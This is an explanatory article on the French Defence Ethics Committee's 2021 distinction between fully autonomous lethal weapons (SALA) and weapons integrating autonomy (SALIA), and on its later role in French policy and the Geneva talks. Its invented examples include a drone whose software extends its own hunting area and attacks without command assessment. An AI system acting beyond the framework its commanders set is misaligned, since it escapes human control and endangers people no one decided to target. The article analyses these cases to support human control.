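# France's distinction between fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA) and lethal weapons integrating autonomy (SALIA)

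## What do SALA and SALIA mean, and why did France need two terms?

France divides lethal weapons with some autonomy into two kinds. It rejects the SALA (*système d'armes létal autonome*, lethal autonomous weapon system), which can change its own rules of operation beyond the framework people have set for it. It accepts the SALIA (*système d'armes létal intégrant de l'autonomie*, lethal weapon system integrating autonomy), which may carry out tasks as critical as engaging a target, but only within limits that a human commander sets.

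The pairing of SALA and SALIA comes from the *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems*, issued on 29 April 2021 by the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body of the French Ministry of the Armed Forces. The opinion has 145 numbered paragraphs, six principles (P1 to P6) and 25 guidelines (G1 to G25, or R1 to R25 in the French original).

### The committee and its question

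Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, founded the defence ethics committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) by an order of 17 July 2019, the Ministère des Armées' *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (2019), and set it up on 10 January 2020. The minister appoints its 18 members for three years, renewable once, eight of them on proposals from the chief of the defence staff, the head of arms procurement and the ministry's secretary-general. In 2021 they included two retired generals, a neurologist, a historian and an engineer from the national aerospace research centre. Bernard Pêcheur, a retired senior member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has chaired the committee from the start, according to its member list. The committee only advises the minister, who decides whether to publish its opinions, and it has no say over the conduct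 of operations. Pêcheur told deputies at a hearing in December 2025 that its purpose is to help the forces keep their operational superiority while preserving their values, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025).

Parly asked the committee for an opinion on "autonomous lethal weapon systems" on the day she set it up (para 19). The government had already renounced them, and in an April 2019 speech she had promised that Terminator would not parade on Bastille Day. But it was unclear which weapons France had given up, because different people used the phrase for very different machines.

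The answer mattered for two bodies of international rules. International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires warring parties to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid civilian harm disproportionate to the expected military advantage, and to take precautions when they attack. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law, insists that these duties fall on people. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) notes that some of the rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts or bans particular weapons on humanitarian grounds. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013, from 2017 in a formal group of governmental experts, and they decide by consensus. In 2019 they affirmed eleven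 guiding principles, none of which defines the weapons in question. Any future ban would therefore depend heavily on whose definition prevailed.

### Three earlier definitions

At the CCW meeting of 20 and 21 August 2019, French diplomats proposed a very narrow definition of SALA. It covered only "fully autonomous" systems, meaning systems that can define or alter the framework of their mission without human validation and can use lethal force without human control or oversight (para 44). The diplomats also asked other states not to confuse such systems with existing weapons that people operate remotely, that are merely automated, or that use artificial intelligence to support a human decision. The French forces' joint doctrine centre, the CICDE, defined fully autonomous weapons in almost the same way. It placed weapons on a scale from remotely operated through supervised and semi-autonomous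 to fully autonomous, and described the last as not subordinate to the chain of command, so that nobody could control them or switch them off. The Defence Ethics Committee observed that both definitions describe an extreme (para 46), and systems that by France's own account did not yet exist. France could therefore renounce SALA without giving up any weapon it had, but the weapons that engineers were actually developing still had no name of their own.

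In *Rapport d'information sur les systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes*, National Assembly members de Ganay and Gouttefarde (2020) defined a SALA as a weapon system able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. They took this wording from Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer, then director of the defence ministry's strategic research institute. They also treated autonomy as a continuum, and borrowed a six-level scale from the researcher Thierry Berthier that runs from L0, a fully remote-controlled weapon, to L5, a weapon without human supervision. They concluded that only an L5 weapon, which people can stop only by physically destroying it, is a SALA.

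The scale doesn't quite match the deputies' wording. A weapon at L4 also selects its target and opens fire by itself, though a supervisor can deactivate it. It seems to fit their wording, yet they left it out. Jeangène Vilmer also sat on the Defence Ethics Committee, which cited his definition (para 48) and then wrote a different one.

Usage is much broader outside the military. The deputies said that campaigners' definition covers all armed robots, regardless of autonomy, including the piloted drones that French forces flew over the Sahel. That is hard to reconcile with Stop Killer Robots' current *Frequently asked questions*, which describes weapons that use sensor processing to choose a target, and to decide where and when to attack, without human approval. A drone whose pilot picks the target and fires does not meet that description.

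The Red Cross definition is close to the campaign's. In the position it adopted in May 2021, within weeks of the French opinion, the ICRC (2022) called a weapon autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person launches or activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what it will hit, a point the ICRC (2026) repeated in March 2026. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts mines, certain loitering munitions (which circle an area before they dive on a target) and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles as autonomous weapons.

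France's test in 2019 was whether the machine could alter its mission, while the ICRC's was whether a person chose the particular target. A weapon that cannot alter its mission but selects its own targets would therefore count as autonomous under the ICRC's test but not under France's. The committee acknowledges in an appendix that the ICRC would consider "autonomous" some systems that the CICDE calls "semi-autonomous", and that the difference matters for weapons already in service.

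### The trouble with "autonomous"

The Defence Ethics Committee thought the word "autonomy" was part of the problem. In philosophy, autonomy is the human ability to define one's own rules, and in medicine it is the ability to manage everyday life unaided (para 50). Machines do not set their own rules. The committee reasons that a machine's autonomy is automation run by software, and that people write the software's rules, including any rule that lets the machine disregard the others (para 4). It considers human-sounding words such as "autonomous" or "intelligent" misleading when people apply them to objects (para 34), and it tried to keep them out of its own text (para 35). The eleven CCW principles also include one against anthropomorphising these technologies.

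The word "autonomy" was too widespread to drop, so the committee adopted its meaning in robotics, "decision-making autonomy". A robot has this kind of autonomy when it can operate independently of any other agent, human or machine, by computing and then performing non-trivial actions in changing surroundings (para 51). The robot still depends on its designer and user, because they choose which tasks to give it and it carries them out in compliance with a specification.

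This makes the vocabulary odd. The SALIA is autonomous in the roboticists' sense because it acts alone but within its specification. The SALA can operate outside its specification, and it keeps the word "autonomous" in its name because international usage had put it there.

### The two definitions

Both definitions stand in para 52. A weapon is a SALA if it meets two conditions:

- Its makers have programmed it to be capable of changing its own rules of operation, in particular those on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use.
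- It can compute a decision to act without any assessment of the situation by the military command. (The committee understands "assessment" as the reasoning by which a commander weighs every factor in the military situation and decides what to do.)

The committee records in a note that some experts consider a machine that modifies its own programming a contradiction in terms, since a person must have made the change possible and so must have programmed it. The word "programmed" addresses this objection. Under para 52, a SALA need not have escaped its makers' control, because they built it to be able to go beyond its framework.

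Because the conditions are joined by "and", a weapon must meet both to be a SALA. This excludes a weapon that fires without any officer having assessed the situation but follows fixed rules, and one that rewrites its rules but waits for the command's assessment before acting. Para 52 leaves open how to classify such weapons.

A SALIA is a lethal weapon system containing automation and software. The command must be able to assign it tasks in certain critical functions, and must do so under its own responsibility, after assessing the situation, within limits of time and space and subject to conditions. The weapon must also have technical safeguards or built-in characteristics that prevent failures, misuse, and the command from giving up two of its duties, situation assessment and reporting. The committee adds in P5 that the distinction between SALA and SALIA cannot depend solely on people using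 the weapon properly.

The critical functions in the definition are identification, classification, interception and engagement. Despite the definition's language about human command, a SALIA may find, recognise and attack a target without anyone approving that particular shot, provided it stays within the limits. The committee drafted questions for the legal review of such weapons, including whether the system should be able to open fire without human intervention, and whether on enemies or only on enemy systems. It would have had little reason to ask this if the definition already ruled it out. A SALIA may never compute a lethal decision that would change its own field of operation (para 53). Many SALIA would be autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition.

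### What the English text changes

The official English version of the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) calls a SALA a LAWS, for "lethal autonomous weapon system", the usual term in the Geneva talks. No English term existed for SALIA, and the committee suggested PALWS, "partially autonomous lethal weapon system", in a note to the French original. The choice is unfortunate because "partially" suggests a lower point on a single scale, whereas the committee holds that the two kinds differ in nature (P5). The French name indicates only that the weapon has autonomy built into it.

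Some differences between the French and English definitions matter more. In French, a SALA can use *cette programmation* ("this programming") to compute its decision, which ties the computing to the ability to change rules. The English omits the phrase, so the two abilities look separate. For the SALIA, the French refers to tasks that belong to decision-making autonomy within critical functions. The English refers only to tasks "related to critical functions" and omits decision-making autonomy, the concept on which the committee says it bases its reasoning.

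The English and French texts also differ in para 67, where the committee explains why it does not reject SALIA as it rejects SALA. The English text says that their autonomy is limited *and* that the chain of command keeps control of their use, while the French uses *ou* ("or"). Read literally, the French would make either reason sufficient, although the definition in para 52 requires both limits and command responsibility. The French is the safer guide where the two differ, because it is the version the committee drafted.

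### Sorting real and imagined weapons

The committee chose not to examine weapons case by case (para 37), but the few examples in its text show where the boundaries are.

The CICDE gives a Reaper drone with a crew on the ground as its example of a remotely operated system. The drone may hold its course by itself, or fly home automatically if the radio link fails, but people carry out all the tasks of an ordinary crew from a distance. The committee excludes such systems from the opinion (para 71). The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems Q and A* also distinguishes these drones from autonomous weapons, because human operators select the targets and fire.

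A naval mine that detects a warship, or a proximity fuze that sets off an air-to-air missile near its target, is an automated weapon (para 54). Each has one main sensor to detect an object and one main reaction, to destroy it. The committee considers this mechanism too simple to involve decision-making, so it does not count such weapons as SALIA. This is where it disagrees most with the Red Cross (ICRC), which considers a mine an autonomous weapon, though an unsophisticated one. The committee also classes a weapon's "low-level" functions, such as camouflage or holding altitude, as automation, and thinks they raise no particular ethical issue.

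Decision-support software identifies a possible target and passes it to an officer, who decides whether to attack. The committee considers this software non-lethal in itself and excludes it from the opinion (paras 32 and 54), but accepts that it raises ethical questions for later work. The ICRC's definition also omits such tools. The opinion does cover cyber weapons that can kill, for example through an attack on a hospital or a power plant (para 70).

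The Phalanx, a gun in service since the 1980s that defends American warships at close range, is harder to categorise. Once switched on, it detects, classifies and engages incoming threats without human intervention. The Defence Ethics Committee discusses it in paras 90 to 92 without stating its category, but the context points to SALIA. The discussion illustrates how hard it would be to establish responsibility after an accident with a SALIA, and the committee describes such guns as working within a "pre-determined and limited framework". Elsewhere, it cites the self-protection of ships as an advantage of SALIA (para 120). A year earlier, the deputies de Ganay and Gouttefarde had classed the Phalanx as an automatic system, reasoning that it always responds to a known threat in the same way and cannot adapt when its environment changes. The ICRC counts ship-defence guns of this type as autonomous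 weapons. France has a direct interest in how such guns are classified because, according to the deputies, the combat systems of its own warships can also switch to an automatic mode against missiles.

No real weapon illustrates the SALA, so this example is invented. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy tanks inside a square ten kilometres on each side, for two hours. If the drone searches the square, recognises a tank and strikes it unaided, it is behaving as a SALIA, assuming it has the required safeguards. Now suppose it finds nothing, and its software, as its designers intended, extends the hunting area to a neighbouring valley, where the drone attacks a column although no officer has assessed the situation there. Both conditions hold, and the drone is a SALA. If it had instead reported the empty square and asked for a new area, and the chain of command had explicitly approved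 one, as G7 requires even in an emergency, it would have remained a SALIA. A drone that strays into the valley because its navigation fails is not a SALA under the wording of para 52, since nobody programmed it to change its rules.

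## Why does the committee reject SALA and accept SALIA, and on what conditions?

The Defence Ethics Committee rejects SALA outright because their use of force would not be under military command. It says France should contemplate designing and using SALIA only if a set of guarantees is in place (para 17).

### Four arguments against SALA

The committee called the government's renunciation of SALA "unquestionably sound" (para 60). It gave its reasons briefly (paras 61 to 63 and P3), and most of the premises behind them appear elsewhere in the opinion.

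A SALA would break the chain of command. French military rules make commanders fully responsible for their orders and subordinates responsible for carrying them out (paras 26 and 27), so every use of force should trace back to someone who ordered it. A SALA can engage a target that no commander has assessed, under rules that no commander has set, so some of its attacks would not trace back to anyone's order.

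The constitutional argument is the most specific to France. Articles 5 and 15 of the Constitution make the president head of the armed forces and guarantor of national independence. Articles 20 and 21 put the armed forces at the government's disposal and make the prime minister responsible for national defence. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, concludes from these articles that the government decides on the use of armed force under the president's authority, a principle known as the free disposal of the armed forces. A weapon that alters its own mission takes part of that decision away from the political authorities, so the committee considers its use "absolutely contrary" to the principle (P3).

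The committee cites two decisions for the principle of free disposal, and neither concerns weapons. The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 2014-432 QPC of 28 November 2014* (2014) struck down a rule that barred career soldiers from local elected office. The judges accepted that elected office must not interfere with free disposal, but objected that the rule covered municipal councillors regardless of the soldier's rank or the size of the town. The Council's *Décision n° 2014-450 QPC du 27 février 2015* (2015) upheld a disciplinary sanction known as *arrêts*, on the grounds that free disposal justifies limits on some of soldiers' rights as citizens.

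Both cases were about people in uniform and how far their rights may limit their availability to the government. The committee makes its own, reasonable extension to machines: a weapon under nobody's command must not obstruct the government's decisions any more than a soldier's seat on a council may. But a government that knowingly launched a SALA would have chosen freely at that moment, so the argument works only if the authorities must keep their freedom of choice for as long as the weapon operates. The committee seems to assume this, since G5 reserves to the chain of command the power to change or cancel a mission in progress.

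The committee claims only that SALA offer no assurance of complying with IHL, not that a machine could never comply. Its example (note 11) is a soldier threatened by an armed person with an adult's build but a child's features. Soldiers resolve this dilemma differently from case to case, because the decision depends on the context, the rules of engagement and faint signals from the surroundings. Engineers would have to program an answer that people cannot state in advance. The same dilemma could arise for any weapon that fires at people, including a SALIA. But a commander can keep a SALIA away from such dilemmas, for instance by restricting it to incoming missiles over open sea, whereas a SALA could leave the area where its use was safe.

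Finally, the committee argues that SALA contradict military ethics. It names honour, dignity, controlled use of force and humanity as the foundations of a French soldier's commitment (para 62), and an army cannot control force that a machine directs by rules it sets itself. The committee also predicts, without citing evidence, that soldiers would question the decision to let a machine open fire, which could lead to a crisis of identity or cohesion in the forces, and that citizens might withdraw their support for operations (para 63).

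Not all of these arguments apply outside France. The free disposal argument rests wholly on the French Constitution, and the ethical argument rests on the commitments of French soldiers, though other armies profess similar values. IHL binds every state at war, so the IHL argument applies to all of them if its factual premise is right. The chain-of-command argument falls in between. The committee treats continuity of command as a principle of the French forces, but the CCW's guiding principles of 2019 also refer to "a responsible chain of human command and control". Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, also makes commanders criminally responsible for certain crimes committed by forces they failed to control properly. The French emphasis was deliberate, as P1 calls for the whole issue to be examined through the constitutional mission of the armed forces,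 military status and ethics, and the law that governs combat.

### Why the refusal stops short of research

The committee also rejected the manufacture and export of SALA, for the same reasons it rejected their use (Comité d'éthique de la défense, French text, para 64). A state can hardly sell others a weapon that it considers a threat to IHL.

The committee treats research differently because it thought that SALA could become feasible in the medium term and saw no reason to believe that terrorist groups and certain states would refrain from acquiring them (paras 57 and 58). P4 therefore supports research to keep up scientifically, counter an enemy's SALA, and defend French troops and civilians against them. The English version refers to the "likely event" of a SALA attack, while the French calls it only "not improbable". French engineers also need research to develop SALIA.

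The committee also saw a danger that research could slide gradually towards weapons that escape human control, so it wanted a strict ethical framework and compliance checks (para 66). It did not specify where research ends and manufacture begins, for example when engineers build a working prototype to test defences against it. The committee took a more permissive line on military AI in its later *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, written after the European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. It argued that research programmes should face no prohibitions in advance, because France needs to know what an enemy could use even where its own forces could not use it for ethical reasons (para 33).

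### The case for SALIA

De Ganay and Gouttefarde's 2020 report for the Assemblée nationale had already concluded that the armed forces saw no operational value in a fully autonomous lethal weapon. One could therefore object that France rejected a weapon nobody wanted and so made a more realistic one seem respectable.

Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, raised this objection against his own committee and called it a legitimate concern. He replied that the committee had not meant to legitimise any category of autonomous weapon. He argued that people tended to treat autonomy as all or nothing, whereas engineers would add it to weapons gradually. A separate term for SALIA directs the debate to the relevant weapons, and whether they are acceptable depends on conditions. His examples of SALIA were loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Harop and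 the Turkish Kargu-2, and Sea Hunter, an American drone warship. He conceded that the distinction was not new, since the United States had separated autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in 2012.

His reply is convincing about the committee's intentions but less convincing about the effect of its opinion. Under P6, future bans on SALA, in French or international law, should not extend to SALIA that remain under human command. The opinion therefore does protect SALIA as a category, though on conditions.

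The committee expects five benefits from SALIA (paras 77 to 82):

- Performance: SALIA could help to defend against missiles that fly at more than five times the speed of sound and leave very little time to react.
- Pertinence: sensors now produce more data than a soldier in a cockpit can absorb, and weapons that process the data themselves would reduce the overload.
- Precision: software could take more factors into account when it estimates the collateral damage of a strike.
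- Protection: robots could clear a route of improvised explosive devices in place of soldiers.
- Permanence: drones could circle over an area for longer than a human crew could endure.

These are expectations, and the committee reports no trials. Not all of them support letting a machine fire. A robot that clears explosives need not attack anyone, and sorting data for a soldier is close to the decision-support software that the committee excluded from the opinion. Speed and numbers are stronger reasons. If a swarm of small armed drones attacks a base, an officer may not have time to approve every shot. The committee also feared that too much "irenicism", or peaceableness, would leave France weaker than its potential enemies (para 78).

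### The risks the committee concedes

Automation makes people worse at detecting errors and lets their attention wander, so soldiers may come to trust the machine blindly (para 101). They may also refuse to take back control, or lose confidence that they can handle a complex situation. The committee concludes that designers must not rely on a human as the last resort when the automation fails.

A related danger is that soldiers become detached from the use of force. A soldier who no longer performs certain functions may not fully understand what the weapon is doing, may feel less involved in opening fire, and may lose some humanity in combat (para 98). The committee acknowledges that both problems come from the features that make SALIA attractive. The weapons are supposed to lighten soldiers' mental load and speed up their decisions, but in doing so they may cause soldiers to lose control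 of the situation (para 99).

Autonomy may blur responsibility. If an automatic ship-defence gun such as the Phalanx shot down a harmless aircraft, investigators would have to ask who chose to use it in that environment, whether they knew that it could make such an error, and whether its designers had documented the risk (para 92). Jeangène Vilmer accepts that responsibility is harder to establish when a programmer, a manufacturer, a commander and others all share control, but he denies that it is impossible, and compares the problem to the crash of an aircraft on autopilot. The comparison is more helpful for finding the cause of an accident than for deciding who is guilty. Under Article 121-3 of the French Penal Code, which the committee reproduces, people who only indirectly caused an unintended harm are criminally liable only if they broke a duty of care in a manifestly deliberate way,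 or exposed others to a particularly serious risk that they must have known about. If everyone involved had good reason to trust the weapon, investigators could establish the cause of an accident and still find nobody criminally liable.

Faster combat could also encourage escalation (para 96). Leaders might use SALIA when doing so is not fully justified, because no French soldier would be at risk (para 100). Hackers could take control of a weapon or change its targeting, and the lack of a final human check before firing would make this easier (para 94). They could also corrupt the data its software learns from.

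A weapon that learns during a mission, adapting to its surroundings, may also behave in ways that nobody intended, outside its framework of use (para 87). Its abilities may exceed what the chain of command plans to do with it and what the troops have trained for (para 88).

### The five guarantees

The committee answers these risks with five guarantees: command, risk control, compliance, competence and confidence. Its non-binding guidelines spell them out.

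The guidelines on command are the main safeguard against a SALIA becoming a SALA. For each mission, command should set an employment framework defining the target, the limits of space and time, the constraints and the rules of engagement (G6). A SALIA should never operate without a framework or have the capacity to depart from it unless the chain of command intervenes. Because this rule covers the weapon's capacity, it applies to engineers as well as officers. Command must evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions, and only the chain of command may cancel a mission in progress or change its targets (G5). It must also explicitly validate any new framework (G7). The French version applies this requirement "whatever the urgency", while the English version, "in any urgent operational situation", could suggest that it covers only emergencies. Under G8, a SALIA should not be able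 to assign another SALIA a mission that departs from the initial framework without prior validation.

The committee sets a weaker rule for learning during a mission. In G9, it asks only for clear conditions under which such learning may take place, although it would rather keep learning offline, where people can control the data and the changes to the system (para 119). Jeangène Vilmer describes a stricter rule than G9, under which what a weapon learns on a mission should not be used to program new tasks without human involvement.

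To control risk, the ministry must validate a weapon's decision-making functions before the weapon enters service and throughout its life. The committee asks whether targeting and opening fire are special functions that people should keep for themselves (para 122), and leaves the answer to a risk analysis for each weapon.

Compliance depends mainly on legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires any state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. France conducts this review as needed during a weapon's preparation, production and service, and again when a change to its functions could call the earlier legal opinion into question (para 128). The committee wants a complete review whenever engineers build decision-making autonomy into a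 lethal weapon, especially for identification, classification and opening fire (para 129). G15 calls for review methods suited to the new problems. The committee's draft questions include what the weapon should do if collateral damage is uncertain or communications fail, and how late the chain of command can cancel its action. A weapon that keeps learning is particularly hard to review because it may change after the lawyers have assessed it.

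Competence covers training at every level and the means to intervene. Soldiers who supervise a SALIA need enough information to follow the mission and predict the system's objectives (para 132). G17 calls for mechanisms that preserve human control, including emergency deactivation if necessary. The committee's examples are constant communication, location tracking, a device to abort a manoeuvre, orders confirmed by two different means, and self-destruction if the link to command fails (para 133).

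To support confidence in a weapon, its critical functions need a clear process of qualification, the formal demonstration that a system meets its requirements. This process should also make it possible to investigate incidents (G18). The committee wants the most extensive qualification for AI functions that combine a strong impact with little supervision (para 140). The weapon cannot bear responsibility, because it is a thing (para 106). To prevent blurred responsibility, G11 requires a formal list of who is responsible for what, from the weapon's definition to its use. The list would help investigators, but it would not determine what a court should conclude (para 109).

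### A swarm defends a base

An invented mission shows how the command guidelines work together. Twelve armed drones guard a French desert base at night. They are SALIA and have the required safeguards.

Before launch, the commander assesses the situation and sets the framework that G6 requires. The swarm is to destroy armed drones that attack the base, within five kilometres of it, between 22:00 and 04:00, and must not fire over the road to a nearby village. The swarm must be unable to exceed these limits by itself.

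At 01:00, thirty small attack drones cross the five-kilometre line. The swarm may identify them and shoot them down without anyone approving each shot. Its drones may also divide the attackers among themselves, because G8 restricts only assignments that depart from the framework. If the English version of G5 is read literally, the swarm cannot change its "targets", so it could not switch from one attacker to the next. But the French word, *objectifs*, can also mean aims. If it means aims here, the swarm may choose among the attackers but may not replace the defence of the base with another aim.

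The sensors then locate the truck that is launching the attackers, eight kilometres away. Destroying it would end the attack, but G6 forbids this because the truck lies outside the area and is not an armed drone. The swarm may track it from inside the circle. G7 requires an alert to the chain of command, and no drone may attack the truck until it explicitly validates a new framework, so the software may not treat a few seconds of silence as consent. An officer must judge whether the truck is really launching the attackers and who is near it, and might then allow two drones to strike that one vehicle within the next ten minutes.

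Even a quick and careful officer may be unable to approve the strike if engineers have qualified the drones only against other drones. Attacking a truck would then change the drones' field of employment as well as their mission. G18 allows command to modify a mission, but changing the field of employment requires a regulated technical and operational process, which would take longer than ten minutes.

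Suppose four other SALIA are escorting a convoy near the truck. They could reach it sooner, but the swarm may not assign them the attack without prior validation, which G8 requires because the attack departs from the initial framework. If the enemy jams the radio, nobody can give that validation, so none of the SALIA may attack the truck. The swarm can only keep shooting at drones that cross the line, even if the base is being overwhelmed. In this situation, the guidelines reduce the speed that made SALIA attractive. If the officer approves the strike and it destroys the truck, G5 requires command to evaluate the consequences.

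The commander could have avoided much of this at the start. G6 requires limits but sets no maximum, so a commander who expected the truck and had drones qualified to attack vehicles could have drawn a ten-kilometre circle and included launch vehicles among the targets.

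## What has the distinction done in French policy and in the Geneva talks?

The distinction has become French doctrine but apparently not French law. The Defence Ethics Committee's opinions are not binding, and the government responded to this one mainly through its diplomats, who within five months had turned SALA and SALIA into a proposal for international rules. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist deputy who steered a resolution on autonomous weapons through the National Assembly in 2026, told colleagues that the opinion was the basis for the government's doctrine on "killer robots". Pribetich's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* (2026) lists the opinion and the deputies' 2020 report as French groundwork for a treaty, but no statute.

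### From the opinion to WP.4

On 27 September 2021, France submitted a working paper, *Possible consensus recommendations* (WP.4), to the CCW's group of governmental experts. The paper proposed that states commit not to develop, acquire or use "fully" autonomous lethal weapons, and that they regulate "partially" autonomous ones through national measures: legal review, strict testing and qualification, safeguards, training, a chain of responsibility and sufficient human control. These measures are largely the committee's five guarantees in different words. WP.4 also leaves out remotely piloted weapons, automated weapons and "low-level" functions such as holding altitude, as the committee had.

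The diplomats wrote that their guidance drew on France's earlier working papers as well as on the opinion (para 10), and the definitions reflect both. WP.4 defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that acts "without any form of human supervision or dependence on a command chain", by setting its own objectives or by changing its programme or mission without human validation. This resembles the French definition of 2019, and in one respect it is narrower than the committee's. If an operator is watching the hypothetical drone on a screen as it extends its own hunting area into a neighbouring valley, and could call it back, some human supervision remains. The drone would then arguably fall outside the ban in WP.4, although it is a SALA under para 52 of the opinion. WP.4 is wider in another respect, because a weapon that learned to exceed its framework, without being programmed to, could count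 as fully autonomous.

The committee made the safeguards part of the definition of a SALIA, so a weapon that lacks them is not a SALIA, and might not be a SALA either. WP.4 instead requires them for every partially autonomous weapon. This works better as law, because a state cannot avoid the rules by building a less safe weapon.

The committee's English text reserves the term LAWS for SALA. WP.4 uses it for the whole field, which it then divides in two. French diplomats thus in effect presented SALIA as a kind of LAWS that needed regulation, the opposite of what French deputies said five years later.

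The diplomats dropped the constitutional argument against SALA, since it could not persuade other states, and relied instead on IHL and the CCW's guiding principles about human responsibility, human-machine interaction and accountability. They did not repeat the committee's rejection of exports. They also asked states not to "develop" fully autonomous weapons, without mentioning the defensive research that P4 supports.

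WP.4 demands that humans always "make critical decisions over the use of force". This is hard to reconcile with the opinion, which lets command assign engagement to a partially autonomous weapon. If every decision to fire is critical, WP.4 would bar the weapon from engaging any target by itself, but the paper does not define "critical decisions".

### Two tiers, but in what legal form?

In 2017, France and Germany proposed a political declaration, which would have created no legal obligations. In WP.4, France referred more vaguely to a future "normative and operational framework" and did not ask for a treaty. The CCW's Review Conference of December 2021 then ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Bannenberg 2022, *Encadrement des robots tueurs*).

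In July 2022, France proposed the same structure jointly with Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The joint wording made France's position easier for others to share, but it dropped the committee's distinctive test of whether a weapon can change its own rules.

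France later moved towards binding rules. In June 2026, Pribetich listed it with Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain among the EU members that had supported a legally binding instrument, though he did not say when its position had changed. In July 2026, Vincent Ledoux, a deputy from the presidential party, described a more cautious position. He placed France with Germany, Britain and Japan, between some twenty states that wanted an immediate ban and the United States, which considered existing IHL sufficient. Another deputy had submitted a question, published by the Assemblée nationale, asking the government for the country's "exact position" on killer robots.

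### The rolling text

From 2024, the expert group worked on a "rolling text" of possible elements for an instrument, and its chair revised the draft as the talks went on. French deputies took the version of 12 May 2025 as their reference and quoted the group's working definition in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne* (2026). Under that definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system combines one or more weapons with technological components, and can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks.

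This definition is much closer to the Red Cross's than to France's, and it would cover a SALIA that finds and destroys tanks on its own inside its assigned square.

The draft would not necessarily have banned SALIA, because a definition determines which weapons the rules cover, and some of those rules may only restrict a weapon's use. The ICRC wrote in August 2026 that it aimed to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban all of them. France and the ICRC therefore agree that some autonomous weapons should be prohibited and others regulated, but they disagree about which ones to prohibit.

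France's position on controls was close to the mainstream. The United Nations' *Systèmes d'armes létaux autonomes* (2024) summarises the views that states, including France, sent to the Secretary-General. Several states, unnamed in the summary, stressed human involvement in identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging targets. These are the committee's four critical functions, in the same order. Governments also wanted people to be able to limit a weapon's targets, area, duration and scale of use, to change its mission, and to deactivate it. The committee had asked for much the same in G5, G6 and G17.

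Yann Hwang, France's former representative in the expert group, told Pribetich that technical definitions of autonomy had been a sticking point in the negotiations.

### Adjustable automation and the Paris declaration

In January 2025 the Defence Ethics Committee issued its opinion on military AI, available in English as the Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the use of artificial intelligence technologies*. The committee presented it as following on from the 2021 opinion, but none of the 2025 opinion's nine principles and twelve guidelines mentions SALA or SALIA. Principle 8 does preserve the condition that matters most to the distinction, which is that human decisions about using AI systems must remain subordinate to the command's assessment of the situation.

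Under Guideline 6, which is new, AI should, where appropriate, let command "and its delegates" adjust how automated certain functions are. The committee reasons that the criteria for accepting automation are "dictated by the circumstances". For example, a ship's crew might approve each shot when the threat is low and let the defence system fire by itself during a missile attack.

Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, called this a problematic shift. He feared it would permit what arms engineers sometimes call "autonomy contracts", which he thought raised nearly the same problems as SALA. Pribetich replied that the new opinion continued the old one and was not specifically about autonomous weapons.

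Pribetich is right about the category, because people make the adjustment that guideline 6 describes, whereas a SALA would change its own rules. Saintoul was also wrong to say that the 2021 opinion excluded autonomy, since it accepted SALIA. But Saintoul's worry has some basis. Under guideline 6, a weapon could start a mission under close supervision and finish it with very little, and a delegate might make that change instead of the commander who first assessed the situation. Principle 9 requires that decisions taken at lower levels be reported to a higher authority, but the report may arrive after the weapon has fired. The 2021 opinion is stricter when the change amounts to a new employment framework, because G7 requires the chain of command to validate it explicitly.

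A month later, France promoted the rejection of SALA internationally. On 11 February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris, 27 states signed a declaration on maintaining human control in weapon systems that use AI. According to Pribetich, they pledged not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command. They also affirmed that human responsibility and accountability can never be transferred to machines. The declaration's test for which weapons to reject is nearly the same as the one in the 2022 joint paper and differs from the committee's. The declaration is a political commitment, and Pribetich regarded it as a basis for a future treaty.

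### The National Assembly's resolution

Pribetich and other Socialist deputies tabled their resolution, no. 2748, on 5 May 2026 to support a binding treaty and a common European position. Such a resolution does not bind the government, and Pribetich described it as an indication to the executive.

The European affairs committee adopted an amended version, no. 2939, on 17 June. Its members asked the government to put the subject on the EU's agenda and to promote the opening of CCW negotiations in November based on the rolling text. They also called for an international conference of like-minded states.

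In one recital, the deputies quoted the expert group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system and added that it does not cover systems with autonomous functions under human control, "known as SALIA". They wrote that the regulated use of these systems remains conceivable, in accordance with the Defence Ethics Committee's opinion.

The two halves of the recital are inconsistent, because many SALIA meet the definition the deputies quoted. WP.4 had placed SALIA among LAWS so that states would regulate them, whereas the recital excludes them from that category. The exemption makes sense only if "under human control" means that a person decides on each attack. Pribetich understood SALIA this way, writing that the final decision to engage remains a human prerogative, but the committee's definition does not require this. The deputies may therefore have thought they were exempting a more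 closely controlled weapon than the one the committee had accepted.

The explanation accompanying the original proposal adds to the confusion. The extract quoted in Vie publique's *Systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2026) describes an autonomous system as one that can determine how it acts, and may even assign itself a mission or depart from the original intention. This description is close to that of a SALA and much narrower than the expert group's definition.

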